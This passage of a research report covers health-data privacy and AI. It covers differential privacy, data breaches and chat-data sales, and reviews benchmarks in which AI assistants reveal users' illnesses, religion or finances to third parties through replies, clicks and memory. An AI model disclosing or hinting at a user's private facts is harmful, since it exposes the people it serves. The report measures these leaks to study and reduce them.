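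Differentially private training adds noise during training, which directly weakens membership inference but usually makes the model less accurate. The first four rows below come from the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), and the last comes from Jayaraman and Evans.

| Data | Accuracy without it | With stronger privacy | With weaker privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 92.9% | 84.7% (ε = 1) | 91.5% (ε = 10) |
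| MRI scans | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Skin images | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |
| Speech affected by illness | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
| Texas hospital records | 46% | 30% (ε = 1) | Not reported |

The losses are much smaller at ε = 10, but the protection is much weaker too. The noise also did nothing to stop the attack on Hispanic patients in Texas, because that attack used general patterns.

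Differential privacy reduces a model's performance less when the model was first trained on hospital images. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), models first trained on everyday photographs fell from an AUC of 88.8 to 74.5 (out of 100) at ε = 1. Models first trained on hospital images fell only from 90.0 to 83.9, at a stricter ε of 0.7. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found the same advantage in five collections of chest X-rays. However, the noise does not protect the patients whose images were used in the earlier training, unless that training was private too.

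A hospital can train a model to write synthetic records and share those in place of real ones. Without differential privacy, the synthetic records may repeat real ones, as Li's models did. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared private synthetic records with other private methods for assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The best results came from another method, which uses a model trained with differential privacy to teach a second model. Even so, at ε of 4 and 6, this method kept at most 63% of the performance of a model trained without privacy.

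Membership inference against Dufour and Duncan's protected models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. This is limited evidence that the protection works, because Nemecek's attack scored only 0.54 on a clinical model without it.

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the model changes to a coordinator, which combines them. This avoids creating a central database that a thief could copy. But the finished model has still learned from every hospital's records and may repeat them. The changes also carry information about the records, so hospitals may need to add noise to the changes, with a similar loss of accuracy.

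*Unlearning.* A developer may try to remove a record's influence after training, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent. Further training on other data does not do this. Li and colleagues found that a medical model kept up to 87% of its memorised passages after fine-tuning on a new task. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which is expensive for a large model. If the clinic did this for Tomás, the model could no longer reproduce his letter.

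## Experiments on AI assistants: what they reveal and whether less data helps

An AI assistant can reveal a fact about its user even when no one attacks it. Assistants now answer emails and arrange travel, drawing on a memory of earlier conversations. In tests from October 2026, three leading models given a privacy instruction almost never named a user's illness, religion or money problems when writing to a third party, but a reader could still infer the fact in roughly one-sixth to one-quarter of cases. Giving assistants less data reduces such leaks and often makes them only slightly less useful. The main exception is health advice, which can depend on the details a patient wants to keep private.

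### How a hotel booking reveals diabetes

Suppose the packing plant sends Tomás on a three-day safety course. A coordinator emails to ask whether the dates suit him and whether the hotel should know anything, and he tells his assistant to reply. The assistant's software gives the model the email and the notes in the assistant's memory. The model writes that the dates are fine and asks for a minibar fridge for his medication and a low-sugar breakfast. The reply doesn't mention diabetes, but the coordinator, who works for his employer, can easily guess that he has it.

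Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured how often this happens. They built 950 test cases from 10 invented people, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 routine tasks such as booking a hotel or a company dinner, leaving out implausible combinations such as a pregnant man. Six of the attributes were health conditions, including type 1 diabetes, pregnancy and gout. The others were Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. Each test had four steps:

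1. The researchers gave the assistant 27 ordinary notes about a person and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as a tax record listing insulin.
2. The assistant answered an incoming message on the person's behalf.
3. A second model, which saw only the reply, made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.
4. The researchers ran the test again without the three sensitive records, because the reader might guess right by luck or from the ordinary notes.

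They then subtracted the second result from the first:

leak rate = share of cases guessed with the records − share guessed without them

They counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They sampled five replies per case and recorded a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute. The table shows the results with and without an instruction to share only what the recipient needed.

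| Model | Named, no instruction | Inferred, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The instruction cost very little. The share of replies that met all of a task's stated requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

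The zeros in the table understate how much the models disclosed. Huang and colleagues count an attribute as named only if the reply contains a word from a short list (for diabetes, "diabetes", "diabetic", "type 1" and "T1D"). In one of their examples, the assistant asked a conference coordinator for a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin". Their definition treats this and a request for a halal meal as only clues, although most people would call either a plain disclosure. Other clues are subtler, such as an aisle seat for a pregnant traveller or a room away from the lifts for someone with insomnia. The inferred rate is the better measure of harm because it covers both kinds of leak.

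That rate is higher than the rate for a single reply, because a case counts as a leak if any of its five replies leaks. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the instruction, the single-reply rate is roughly between 5% (if each leaking case leaked in one of five replies) and 25% (if it leaked in all five).

When the researchers deleted the words "type 1 diabetes" from a record in the assistant's memory but left the mentions of insulin and a glucose monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked about as often as before (20.6% against 21.0%, counting only the reader's first guess). Redacted hospital notes have the same weakness. A company could truthfully promise not to store diagnoses and still store enough to reveal one. More reasoning before the reply did not reliably reduce leaks either.

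Asking for the fridge may not be a mistake. The researchers treated the request as unnecessary because no record stated a need for one, but a traveller who takes insulin may well want a fridge and be annoyed to arrive without it. They respond that the assistant can ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication, and can check with the user before sending anything revealing. That works for a fridge, but it is harder to request a low-sugar breakfast without hinting at a health condition.

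The reader in these tests was a model told to look for private attributes, which a busy coordinator would not be doing. But a colleague who has seen Tomás inject himself on a break would need fewer clues than a model that knows nothing about him. The invented users' memories also held records about only one sensitive attribute at a time. None of the ten attributes was a legal status. An assistant that knew about Tomás's expired visa might reveal it by turning down a flight and asking for a bus ticket, but the tests did not measure how often that kind of leak happens.

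### Facts that assistants state outright

Earlier tests looked only for facts that an assistant states directly. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models memories about 10 invented people, with roughly 147 facts for each person, and asked the models to write messages to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. They had GPT-5 judge which facts belonged in each message from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

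In the table, "violations" is the share of private facts that a model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them, across five attempts at each task. "Completeness" is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one violation, an AI assistant told a landlord the date the user had lost a nursing licence. In another, an assistant told a loan officer how much weight the user had lost. The risk also grew with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the private facts after one task and 9.6% after 40.

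Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to covering legal status. The life events behind the profiles included undocumented immigration status and criminal records, and the recipients included immigration officers, but Mireshghallah and colleagues report no separate rate for such facts. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the low naming rates in the 2026 tests suggest that newer models state fewer sensitive facts when told to be careful. Direct disclosure still occurs, however. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% when leading models handled simulated office work. Further training can also make disclosure more likely. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

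*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a company can be misled if it tests an assistant only by asking it what is private. In one of the paper's 493 cases, a user whose calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter asks the assistant to email his manager. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing the sensitive information in such cases was acceptable, but when it wrote the messages itself, it leaked that information in 26% of cases, even with a privacy instruction.

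Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, report an even wider gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they act, but they appear to have compared the wrong numbers. They gave agents, assistants that carry out tasks by themselves, 246 tasks on copies of real websites. In their comparison, GPT-4o scores 92% on privacy when questioned and 46% when acting. The 46% matches its score for completing tasks in their main results, where its privacy score is 64%. At 64%, GPT-4o still behaved worse than its answers suggested, while Llama 3.3 behaved better, scoring 88% when acting and 82% when questioned. Questioning a model is therefore an unreliable test of how well it protects privacy, and the error can go in either direction.

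### Clicks, everyday needs and a false officer

An agent that shops online can reveal facts about its user through its clicks, without writing anything. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants cheap glucose test strips and whose emails also show that she is divorced. The agent needs to know about her diabetes, but if it also clicks on a filter for recently divorced people, the shop can record her marital status.

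The researchers ran agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay. In the Amazon runs with GPT-4o and one popular browsing tool, they counted 905 clicks and similar actions that directly reflected an irrelevant fact, compared with 182 cases of typed text. These counts exaggerate the harm, because the irrelevant facts included trivial ones such as a preference for Bluetooth. Still, they show that a filter on outgoing text would miss most of what the shop can observe. In a small trial with 13 invented users, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 59% to 86%. The trial is too small to show that privacy instructions generally backfire in shopping, and such instructions worked much better for written messages.

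People often try to protect themselves by describing what they need and leaving out why. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that they told assistants about disability "by need rather than by name", for example by asking for ideas for a wheelchair-accessible date. The assistants' memory spared them from repeating themselves, but it also carried disability information into conversations where it did not belong. Describing needs is a sensible habit with a chatbot, but it gives much less protection once the assistant passes the need on, because a recipient can infer an illness from a request for a fridge or a low-sugar meal.

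Recipients may also press for more information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play both sides of conversations in which one character wants the other's private information. In one, a scammer posing as an immigration officer tells a woman that he cannot review her citizenship application without her Social Security number. She asks for an official way to check who he is. He replies that the secure portal requires the same number and warns that delay threatens her immigration status, and she gives him the number.

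In the main set-up, the characters always gave information to people entitled to it, and never gave it to someone with no relevant role when nothing in the situation called for it. They did worse when a real process needed the information but the wrong person asked. Characters with a sceptical personality shared less with impostors, but sometimes also refused the rightful recipient. The experiment tested models playing people, and the information the woman lost was a Social Security number, so it doesn't measure how often assistants reveal immigration status. It is still a useful warning about assistants that negotiate alone, since someone posing as an officer could put the same pressure on one that holds Tomás's visa details.

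### Measuring what a task needs

The simplest protection is for the assistant not to have the fact. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned the legal duty of data minimisation into something measurable. They define the minimum as the most private version of a prompt that still gets a good enough answer:

maximise privacy(changed prompt), subject to usefulness(answer) ≥ γ

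Here γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The software can keep each personal detail, make it vaguer or remove it. Suppose Tomás pastes in his clinic letter and asks what the new dose means. The software first tests each detail separately. If removing the insulin dose and making it vaguer both worsen the answer, the dose stays. The software then removes as many of the other details as it can and checks the answer again. If quality has dropped, it restores details step by step until a version passes, perhaps adding "in his forties" in place of a birth date. For everyday requests, it puts the real details back into the answer, and a judge model compares the result with the answer to the original prompt.

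The researchers applied this to 315 prompts from real chatbot conversations. These are the shares of personal details that the software could remove, had to keep or could make vaguer:

| Model answering the prompt | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19% | 11% | 70% |

Stronger models needed fewer details. GPT-5 could do without 97% of the details in questions from medical and legal tests. This figure is less impressive because the researchers kept only questions that every model, even the smallest, had answered correctly five times out of five. The details they discuss are also mostly names, places, dates, jobs and contact information. A doctor rarely needs a patient's name to make a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence that a model could do without a symptom.

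The search measures oversharing, but it could not protect Tomás by itself. To compare answers, the software must first send the full prompt to the model he wants to keep it from. A usable tool would have to predict which details matter, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were poor at this. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. Vaguer wording is also easier to reverse than removal. Other models recovered 6% to 15% of the details that the software had made vaguer and 3% to 8% of those it had removed.

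### Redacting on the device

A small model on Tomás's phone could remove details before a prompt leaves it, send the rest to a stronger model, and put the details back into the answer. How much the answer suffers depends on which details it removes. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small local model answered prompts with and without placeholders for the personal details, and a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt 75% to 80% of the time. The samples contained only 20 to 50 prompts, and a preference doesn't show how much worse the other answer was. Still, the contrast with Zhou's results makes sense, because Zhou's software looked for changes that would still let a strong model answer well, while this test replaced details without checking whether the answer needed them.

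Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, tested which details matter for which requests. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had a scoring model rate the answers. The scores have no natural unit, so they are mainly useful for comparison. Removing a health statement lowered the score by 5.78 when the user wanted a personal or supportive conversation, but raised it by 0.19 when the user wanted a specific task carried out, where the health statement was mostly a distraction.

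The experiments also tested replacing real details with invented ones. For specific tasks, this was 14.04 points worse than removing a health statement, because the model based its answer on the wrong illness. For supportive conversations, inventing a detail worked slightly better than leaving it out. Replacing Tomás's diabetes with asthma might therefore work in a chat about feeling tired, but it would be dangerous if he asked about medication.

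Liu and colleagues used these findings to train Veilmind-4B, a model small enough to run locally that decides what to remove or replace based on what the user is asking. They report that it leaked little and kept answers substantially more useful than earlier privacy tools did.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) found that the queries agents send to outside services contained an average of 5.9 sensitive items each, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Medical details appeared even in travel and financial queries. When queries containing sensitive data were blocked under the strictest setting, agents completed only 3% of tasks. Rewriting the queries to remove unnecessary items reduced exposure to nearly zero in four of five subject areas. The exception was travel, because bookings require a name.

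Running the whole assistant on the phone would avoid sending anything to the company, but the model would be weaker. Zhou's smallest model needed 70% of the personal details to keep its answers intact, though this matters less if the details never leave the phone. The researchers excluded every exam question that this model got wrong, so their results cannot show how much medical accuracy a patient would lose by using it.

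### Separated memories

An assistant could also keep health notes apart from work notes and open only the set that a task requires. The control runs in *InferPriv* show the best case for this separation, because the assistant had no sensitive records to leak and the tasks did not need them. In the older memory tests, when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more facts that GPT-5 should withhold, it leaked more of them, while the share of necessary facts in its messages stayed the same.

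Sorting notes by subject would not be enough to prevent leaks. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed but also leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. Sorting by subject would put both kinds in the same folder. Direct evidence on sorted memories is also scarce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested only memories stored as one flat list.

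A person or program must still choose which notes to open. Roh and colleagues had already marked which facts each shopping task needed. When they removed the other facts and checked the result by hand, task success rose in seven of twelve settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell clearly in only one. Each setting had about 30 tasks, so the smaller changes amount to one or two purchases. Some agents also judged their own success. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model decide what to filter out beforehand, with unsatisfactory results. Their best defence was an instruction with worked examples, which cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 36% to 9%, while task success fell from 46% to 42%.

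*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that 5% of the text in a user's chat history could personalise answers as well as the full history, but the selected text sometimes included a preference the user had asked the assistant to forget. If Tomás asks his assistant to forget his visa, the company has to delete it from the stored history, because selecting shorter extracts will not reliably leave it out.

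### Does good health advice need the details?

A chatbot, like a doctor, may give worse advice when it knows less about a person. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) adds that the most relevant information may be something a user does not know to share. Tomás might ask whether metformin is safe before a night shift without mentioning his kidney function, which affects whether he should take the drug at all. A connected patient portal could supply his lab results, but if a privacy tool removed them, the chatbot might give him dangerous advice.

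The objection is strong for medical facts in a medical question, and none of these experiments refutes it. Zhou's medical questions mainly tested the removal of details that identify people. Liu's prompts covered requests of every kind, and a scoring model rated the answers, with no doctor checking whether the advice was safe. The objection is much weaker for Tomás's name, patient number and visa, which are irrelevant to a question about metformin. It fails almost completely for messages to third parties, because the course coordinator does not need his insulin dose to book a room, even if a chatbot may need it to advise him.

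Some identifying details, such as his night shifts, also affect when he should eat and take his medicine. Removing his name from the prompt gives him limited privacy, because he is logged in to an account that the company can link to him. It helps mainly if the text later reaches someone without the account details, such as a lawyer reading de-identified chats in a court case.

Immigration questions create the same conflict. Tomás can leave out his name and the clinic's when he asks how to fill in the form, but he has to mention a dismissed shoplifting charge to find out whether to declare it. These experiments did not measure how much worse immigration advice becomes when the user leaves such facts out.

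## Records of breaches and data practices in deployed systems

Health data in deployed systems mostly leaks because staff paste it into tools their hospital never approved, developers leave databases unsecured, or thieves trick a supplier's employees into giving them access. The best safeguard depends on the cause. Encryption, for example, stops a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop an employee from opening a file and uploading it to a chatbot.

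### Staff who use the wrong tool

*Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports a typical case from October 2026, in which a worker uploaded patient data to an AI tool that the hospital had not approved. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news site's account, the file was a spreadsheet of admissions and treatment between May and September. It may have included names, record numbers, dates, departments and medicines, but no Social Security numbers or bank details.

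The spreadsheet apparently had no column for diagnoses, but if Tomás had been on the list, his insulin would have revealed his diabetes. The hospital offered patients credit monitoring, which helps when a thief opens accounts in someone's name but not when an employer finds out what medication a patient takes.

Johns Hopkins told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the document, and asked the AI company to delete the information. The employee could clear only their own chat history, so removing the data from the company's servers depended on the company.

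Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that people at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology patients' data into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's rules. Yam News (2026), in a summary of HIPAA Journal's reporting, dates the uploads to 10–20 June. Weill Cornell discovered them on 6 September and published a notice on 5 November, 60 days later, the longest HIPAA allows for telling patients.

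Weill Cornell stressed that the data contained no names, addresses or phone numbers. But it did contain diagnoses and treatment plans, along with medical record numbers and exact dates, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor method counts as identifiers. A person with access to the hospital's files could quickly identify a patient from a record number, though an outsider would struggle to.

On 25 May, during a study at Loma Linda University Health (2026) in California, someone accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and details of orthopaedic care. The organisation's ethics board had approved the study, but ethics approval covers a study's design and doesn't prevent accidental uploads.

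Yam News reports that an employee of the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a psychiatric facility in Washington State, repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medicines. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients. Similar incidents affected four patients at Western State Hospital, another psychiatric facility in the state, which also treats people sent there by criminal courts. If any of the four were in that group, the uploads could have exposed both their health and their legal status.

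Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records into the AI service, which answers clinicians' medical questions. According to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), the organisation's chief information officer then faced objections. That isn't surprising, since 952,008 US clinicians sent OpenEvidence 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Doctors can still open a blocked tool on a personal phone, where the hospital can neither block it nor see what they type.

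Blocking unapproved AI tools works better when staff have an approved alternative. UCI Health in California lets staff use patient data in Abridge, which drafts appointment notes, and in AI features built into its records system, provided they sign in with their work accounts. It generally forbids patient data in its own general-purpose chatbot and in the AI features of Teams and Zoom.

Approved AI tools often differ from forbidden ones in their contracts. The law firm Holland & Hart notes that the consumer versions of AI tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft typically come without a business associate agreement. Such an agreement would have limited what the recipient could do with the spreadsheet the Johns Hopkins employee uploaded, but it would not have prevented the upload. Tighter access control might have, because few employees need to export a list of 3,182 named patients.

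*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes unauthorised AI agents as the next version of this problem. An agent running under a doctor's login can open everything the doctor can, whereas a chatbot receives only what an employee gives it. Hospitals would therefore need to give agents their own, much narrower permissions.

### Chats that strangers could read

In the summer of 2025, strangers could find some people's ChatGPT conversations through Google. Users could share a chat by creating a link, and ticking a box made the chat "discoverable", which let search engines list it. Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats in July, some of them about mental health. OpenAI removed the option within days, but 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000. In August, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI,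 in search results. Grok's users had only pressed a share button, with no warning that search engines would list the page.

Neither case involved a break-in, so encryption and passwords were irrelevant. Better defaults would have helped, such as links that expire and an instruction to search engines not to index shared pages. Removing the pages from Google did not delete the copies that other people had already made.

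Developers have also left whole databases open. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that the developer of an app called Chat & Ask AI had misconfigured a cloud database, exposing about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including questions about suicide.

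Anyone could access both databases without a login, so requiring one would have prevented the leaks. Encrypting the disks would not have helped, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone who has access to it.

### What a company does not keep

Every safeguard described so far can fail, usually because somebody makes a mistake. Deleting data limits the harm when that happens, because a thief can't copy deleted records. An app that receives 10,000 health questions a day and keeps them all will hold about 11 million after three years. If it deleted each question after 30 days, it would hold only 300,000, and a thief who copied the database once would get 97% fewer. The thief would get no questions if the app never stored them.

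In November 2025, a thief copied data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The thief got the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers, but no chats, because OpenAI had never sent chats to Mixpanel.

Short retention periods help less against an intruder who keeps access over time. Michigan Medicine told patients that between October 2023 and November 2025, outsiders wrongly obtained records through a national network that hospitals use to exchange patients' files. Epic, which makes the hospital's records software, has sued Health Gorilla and several others, alleging that companies obtained records by posing as health care providers, using fictitious websites, shell companies and sham provider numbers. If that is right, the network worked as designed but delivered records to people who should never have had access to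 it. Access control is the safeguard that matters here, specifically checks on who is requesting records and whether they really treat the patient.

Hospitals can't simply delete their own records either, because the law requires them to keep files for years and Tomás's doctor needs his old blood sugar results. Deletion works much better for chat logs and the copies suppliers hold.

### Suppliers that patients have never heard of

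Hospitals pass records to many other companies, and an attack on one of them can expose patients of dozens of hospitals. Xsolis sells hospitals AI software for utilisation management, which means checking whether a patient's care is necessary and whether an insurer should pay for it. On 20 January 2026, someone used a phishing message, designed to trick employees, to get into part of its systems and copy files. Xsolis (2026) says the files may have included names, addresses, Social Security numbers and information about medical treatment. Teiss' *Healthcare AI firm Xsolis discloses breach affecting nearly 1.4 million patients* reports that the breach affected 1,396,519 people.

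Xsolis discovered the intrusion on 22 January and announced it more than four months later, on 5 June. In its letter to patients, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the company first had to explain that their healthcare provider used a vendor called Xsolis.

The intruder got into Xsolis, an AI company, through an employee's mistake, and nothing in the company's notice suggests an attack on its models. Logins that require a physical security key resist most phishing, and limits on each account reduce what an intruder can reach. Data minimisation would also have helped, because software that reviews hospital stays needs treatment details but has no obvious need for Social Security numbers.

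The chain of companies handling patient data can be longer. Radiology Ltd.'s *Vendor Data Privacy Incident Notice* explains that the imaging practice gets administrative services from Lumexa Imaging, which had hired another vendor. Someone began taking patients' documents from that vendor on 31 March 2026. On 9 April, nine days later, Lumexa heard of suspicious activity and immediately disconnected its systems from the vendor.

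The Oracle Health breach shows the risk of leaving data with a supplier too long. An intruder got into old systems at the company, formerly called Cerner, as early as 22 January 2025. UMC Health System learned of the breach only on 20 October, after law enforcement had asked for a delay in notifying hospitals and patients (UMC Health System, 2026). The breach also affected Baylor Scott & White, although its Lake Pointe hospital in Texas no longer used the supplier for its records.

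A contract requiring the supplier to delete a former customer's records, and to prove it had done so, might have protected the Lake Pointe patients. HIPAA contracts already call for return or destruction "where feasible", but that condition makes it easy for a supplier to keep an old archive running.

Penalties for breaches arrive too late to limit the harm. In March 2026, the US health department settled with MMG Fusion, a software supplier, over an intrusion in December 2020. The health information of 15 million people had ended up on the dark web (Physicians Practice, 2026), and it can't be retrieved.

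### More intrusions with AI's help

Intruders now use AI too. *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) warns that AI exposes hospitals to intrusions as well as data risks, and stresses strict authorisation. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) says the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

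Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers every kind of organisation and doesn't separate out health care.

None of the health organisations and suppliers above has blamed an AI-assisted attacker, and the intrusions at Xsolis and Oracle Health happened well before the autumn. The rise in AI-assisted attacks matters for health data mainly because cheap, persistent attacks are likely to reach small clinics and suppliers that attackers once ignored.

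### How much goes uncounted

Official totals are large but hard to interpret. *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, counts 197 breaches in a year and more than 3.5 million notices to residents. One person can receive several notices. State law requires a report to the attorney general only when a breach affects more than 500 residents, so incidents as small as those at the two psychiatric facilities can fall below the threshold.

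Many uploads are probably never discovered. Weill Cornell took 11 weeks to notice uploads by its own people, and a hospital has little chance of noticing a question typed into a personal phone. HIPAA Journal figures cited by Yam News suggest that 40% of hospital staff had found colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and that 20% had used one themselves. Those users may not have entered patient data, but US hospitals employ millions of people, so if even a small share of them did, the handful of published incidents would be a tiny part of the total.

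Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database and reported it to the company, but someone less honest may have found it earlier without reporting it.

Harm to individuals is even harder to count. Xsolis said in June that it knew of no misuse of the stolen data. Companies often say this after a breach, but they are rarely in a position to know. If an insurer turned Tomás down or a manager stopped giving him shifts, he would have no way to trace the decision to a stolen file. Harm is clearest when the thief contacts the victims. In Finland in 2020, a man who had stolen therapy notes from the Vastaamo clinics, which had about 33,000 patients, emailed patients and threatened to publish their notes unless they paid.

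Incident records contain almost no information about legal status. None of these organisations lists immigration status among the exposed data, but several list "medical treatment information" or something similar. That category would include a doctor's note about an expired visa, and nobody would count the note separately.

### When the chats are for sale

A company can also pass on sensitive chats openly, by selling itself. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users' conversations are among the assets it could sell to pay its creditors.

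Washington and a bipartisan group of other states raised concerns in Character.AI's bankruptcy case about harm to children and the handling of sensitive information, and asked for protections in any sale (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). TechSpot (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to selling users' conversations (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*).

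In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which the court still has to approve. User data has not yet been transferred. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it will move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

US bankruptcy law gives users some protection if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids sharing their personal data with outsiders. The company must then follow the policy or get the court's approval, with an independent ombudsman advising on privacy. But most privacy policies expressly allow a transfer when the business changes ownership, so the protection often doesn't apply.

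Encryption and access control don't protect users' data when a company is sold, because the buyer gets the keys. Only deleting the data before the sale protects it completely. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers asked it to delete their data within three months. The rest had either decided to stay or never got round to asking. A company that automatically deleted old chats would also protect users who don't ask.

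### What health chatbots promise

ChatGPT's health feature holds more sensitive data than most chatbots do. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* calls it a dedicated space, but it has become less separate from other chats. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in January 2026, it promised that health conversations would have their own memory and that nothing from them would carry over into other chats. Since July, any conversation can draw on a user's connected records with the user's permission. This makes the feature more useful to Tomás when he plans his meals, but it also removes a barrier that would have kept his insulin use out of an email to his employer.

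OpenAI also said in January that it protected health chats with extra encryption. This helps if someone steals the stored files, but OpenAI can still access the chats because it has to process them to answer.

Most of what the public knows about these practices comes from the company, and the outside evidence is patchy.

| Subject | What OpenAI has said | What outside evidence there is |
|---|---|---|
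| Training | It does not train on connected records or on chats that use them | Outsiders can't inspect the training data |
| Memory | It trained an earlier memory system not to store sensitive details unless asked | Dash and colleagues found health details in the memories of 35% of the users they studied |
| Use in other chats | Connected records appear only where relevant and permitted | In tests with invented users, assistants often revealed illnesses in routine messages |
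| Deletion | It deletes synced records within 30 days of disconnection | In 2025, a court order made it keep chats that users had deleted |

Only the second row directly compares a promise with what the system did, and the two didn't match. The court order is a different kind of problem, because OpenAI may have fully intended to delete those chats, but a company can't keep a promise to delete data if a court forbids it.

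Other companies make similar promises. When Anthropic let some users connect health records to Claude in January 2026, it said it would not train on them. Jordan Dale, who leads health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, doubts that such terms guide many people's choices. He says in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) that "very few consumers" read the policies on storage and training.

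*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, still sees little transparency about how AI companies handle sensitive data, according to Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*. The newer promises about connected medical records are stricter than the policies she audited.

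An audit of this kind can establish what a company claims the right to do, but the company may do less than its policy allows, or more, as the period-tracking app Flo did. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed this in 2019 by testing what data the app sent from a phone. The same test would reveal very little about a chatbot, because every message goes to the company's servers and testing the phone can't show what happens to it there.

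## Surveys and interviews on disclosure, understanding and consent

Even an accurate privacy policy does little for users who cannot tell what their messages reveal. In the most direct test so far, people did only slightly better than chance at judging what a language model could infer from a short text. That is a problem for any law that relies on informed consent, because nobody can knowingly agree to an inference they don't expect. Interviews suggest that people confide in a chatbot because it doesn't judge them, costs little and answers at once. By contrast, many immigrants fear that the details they give a clinic will reach immigration officers, and some stay away for that reason.

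### Guessing what a model can infer

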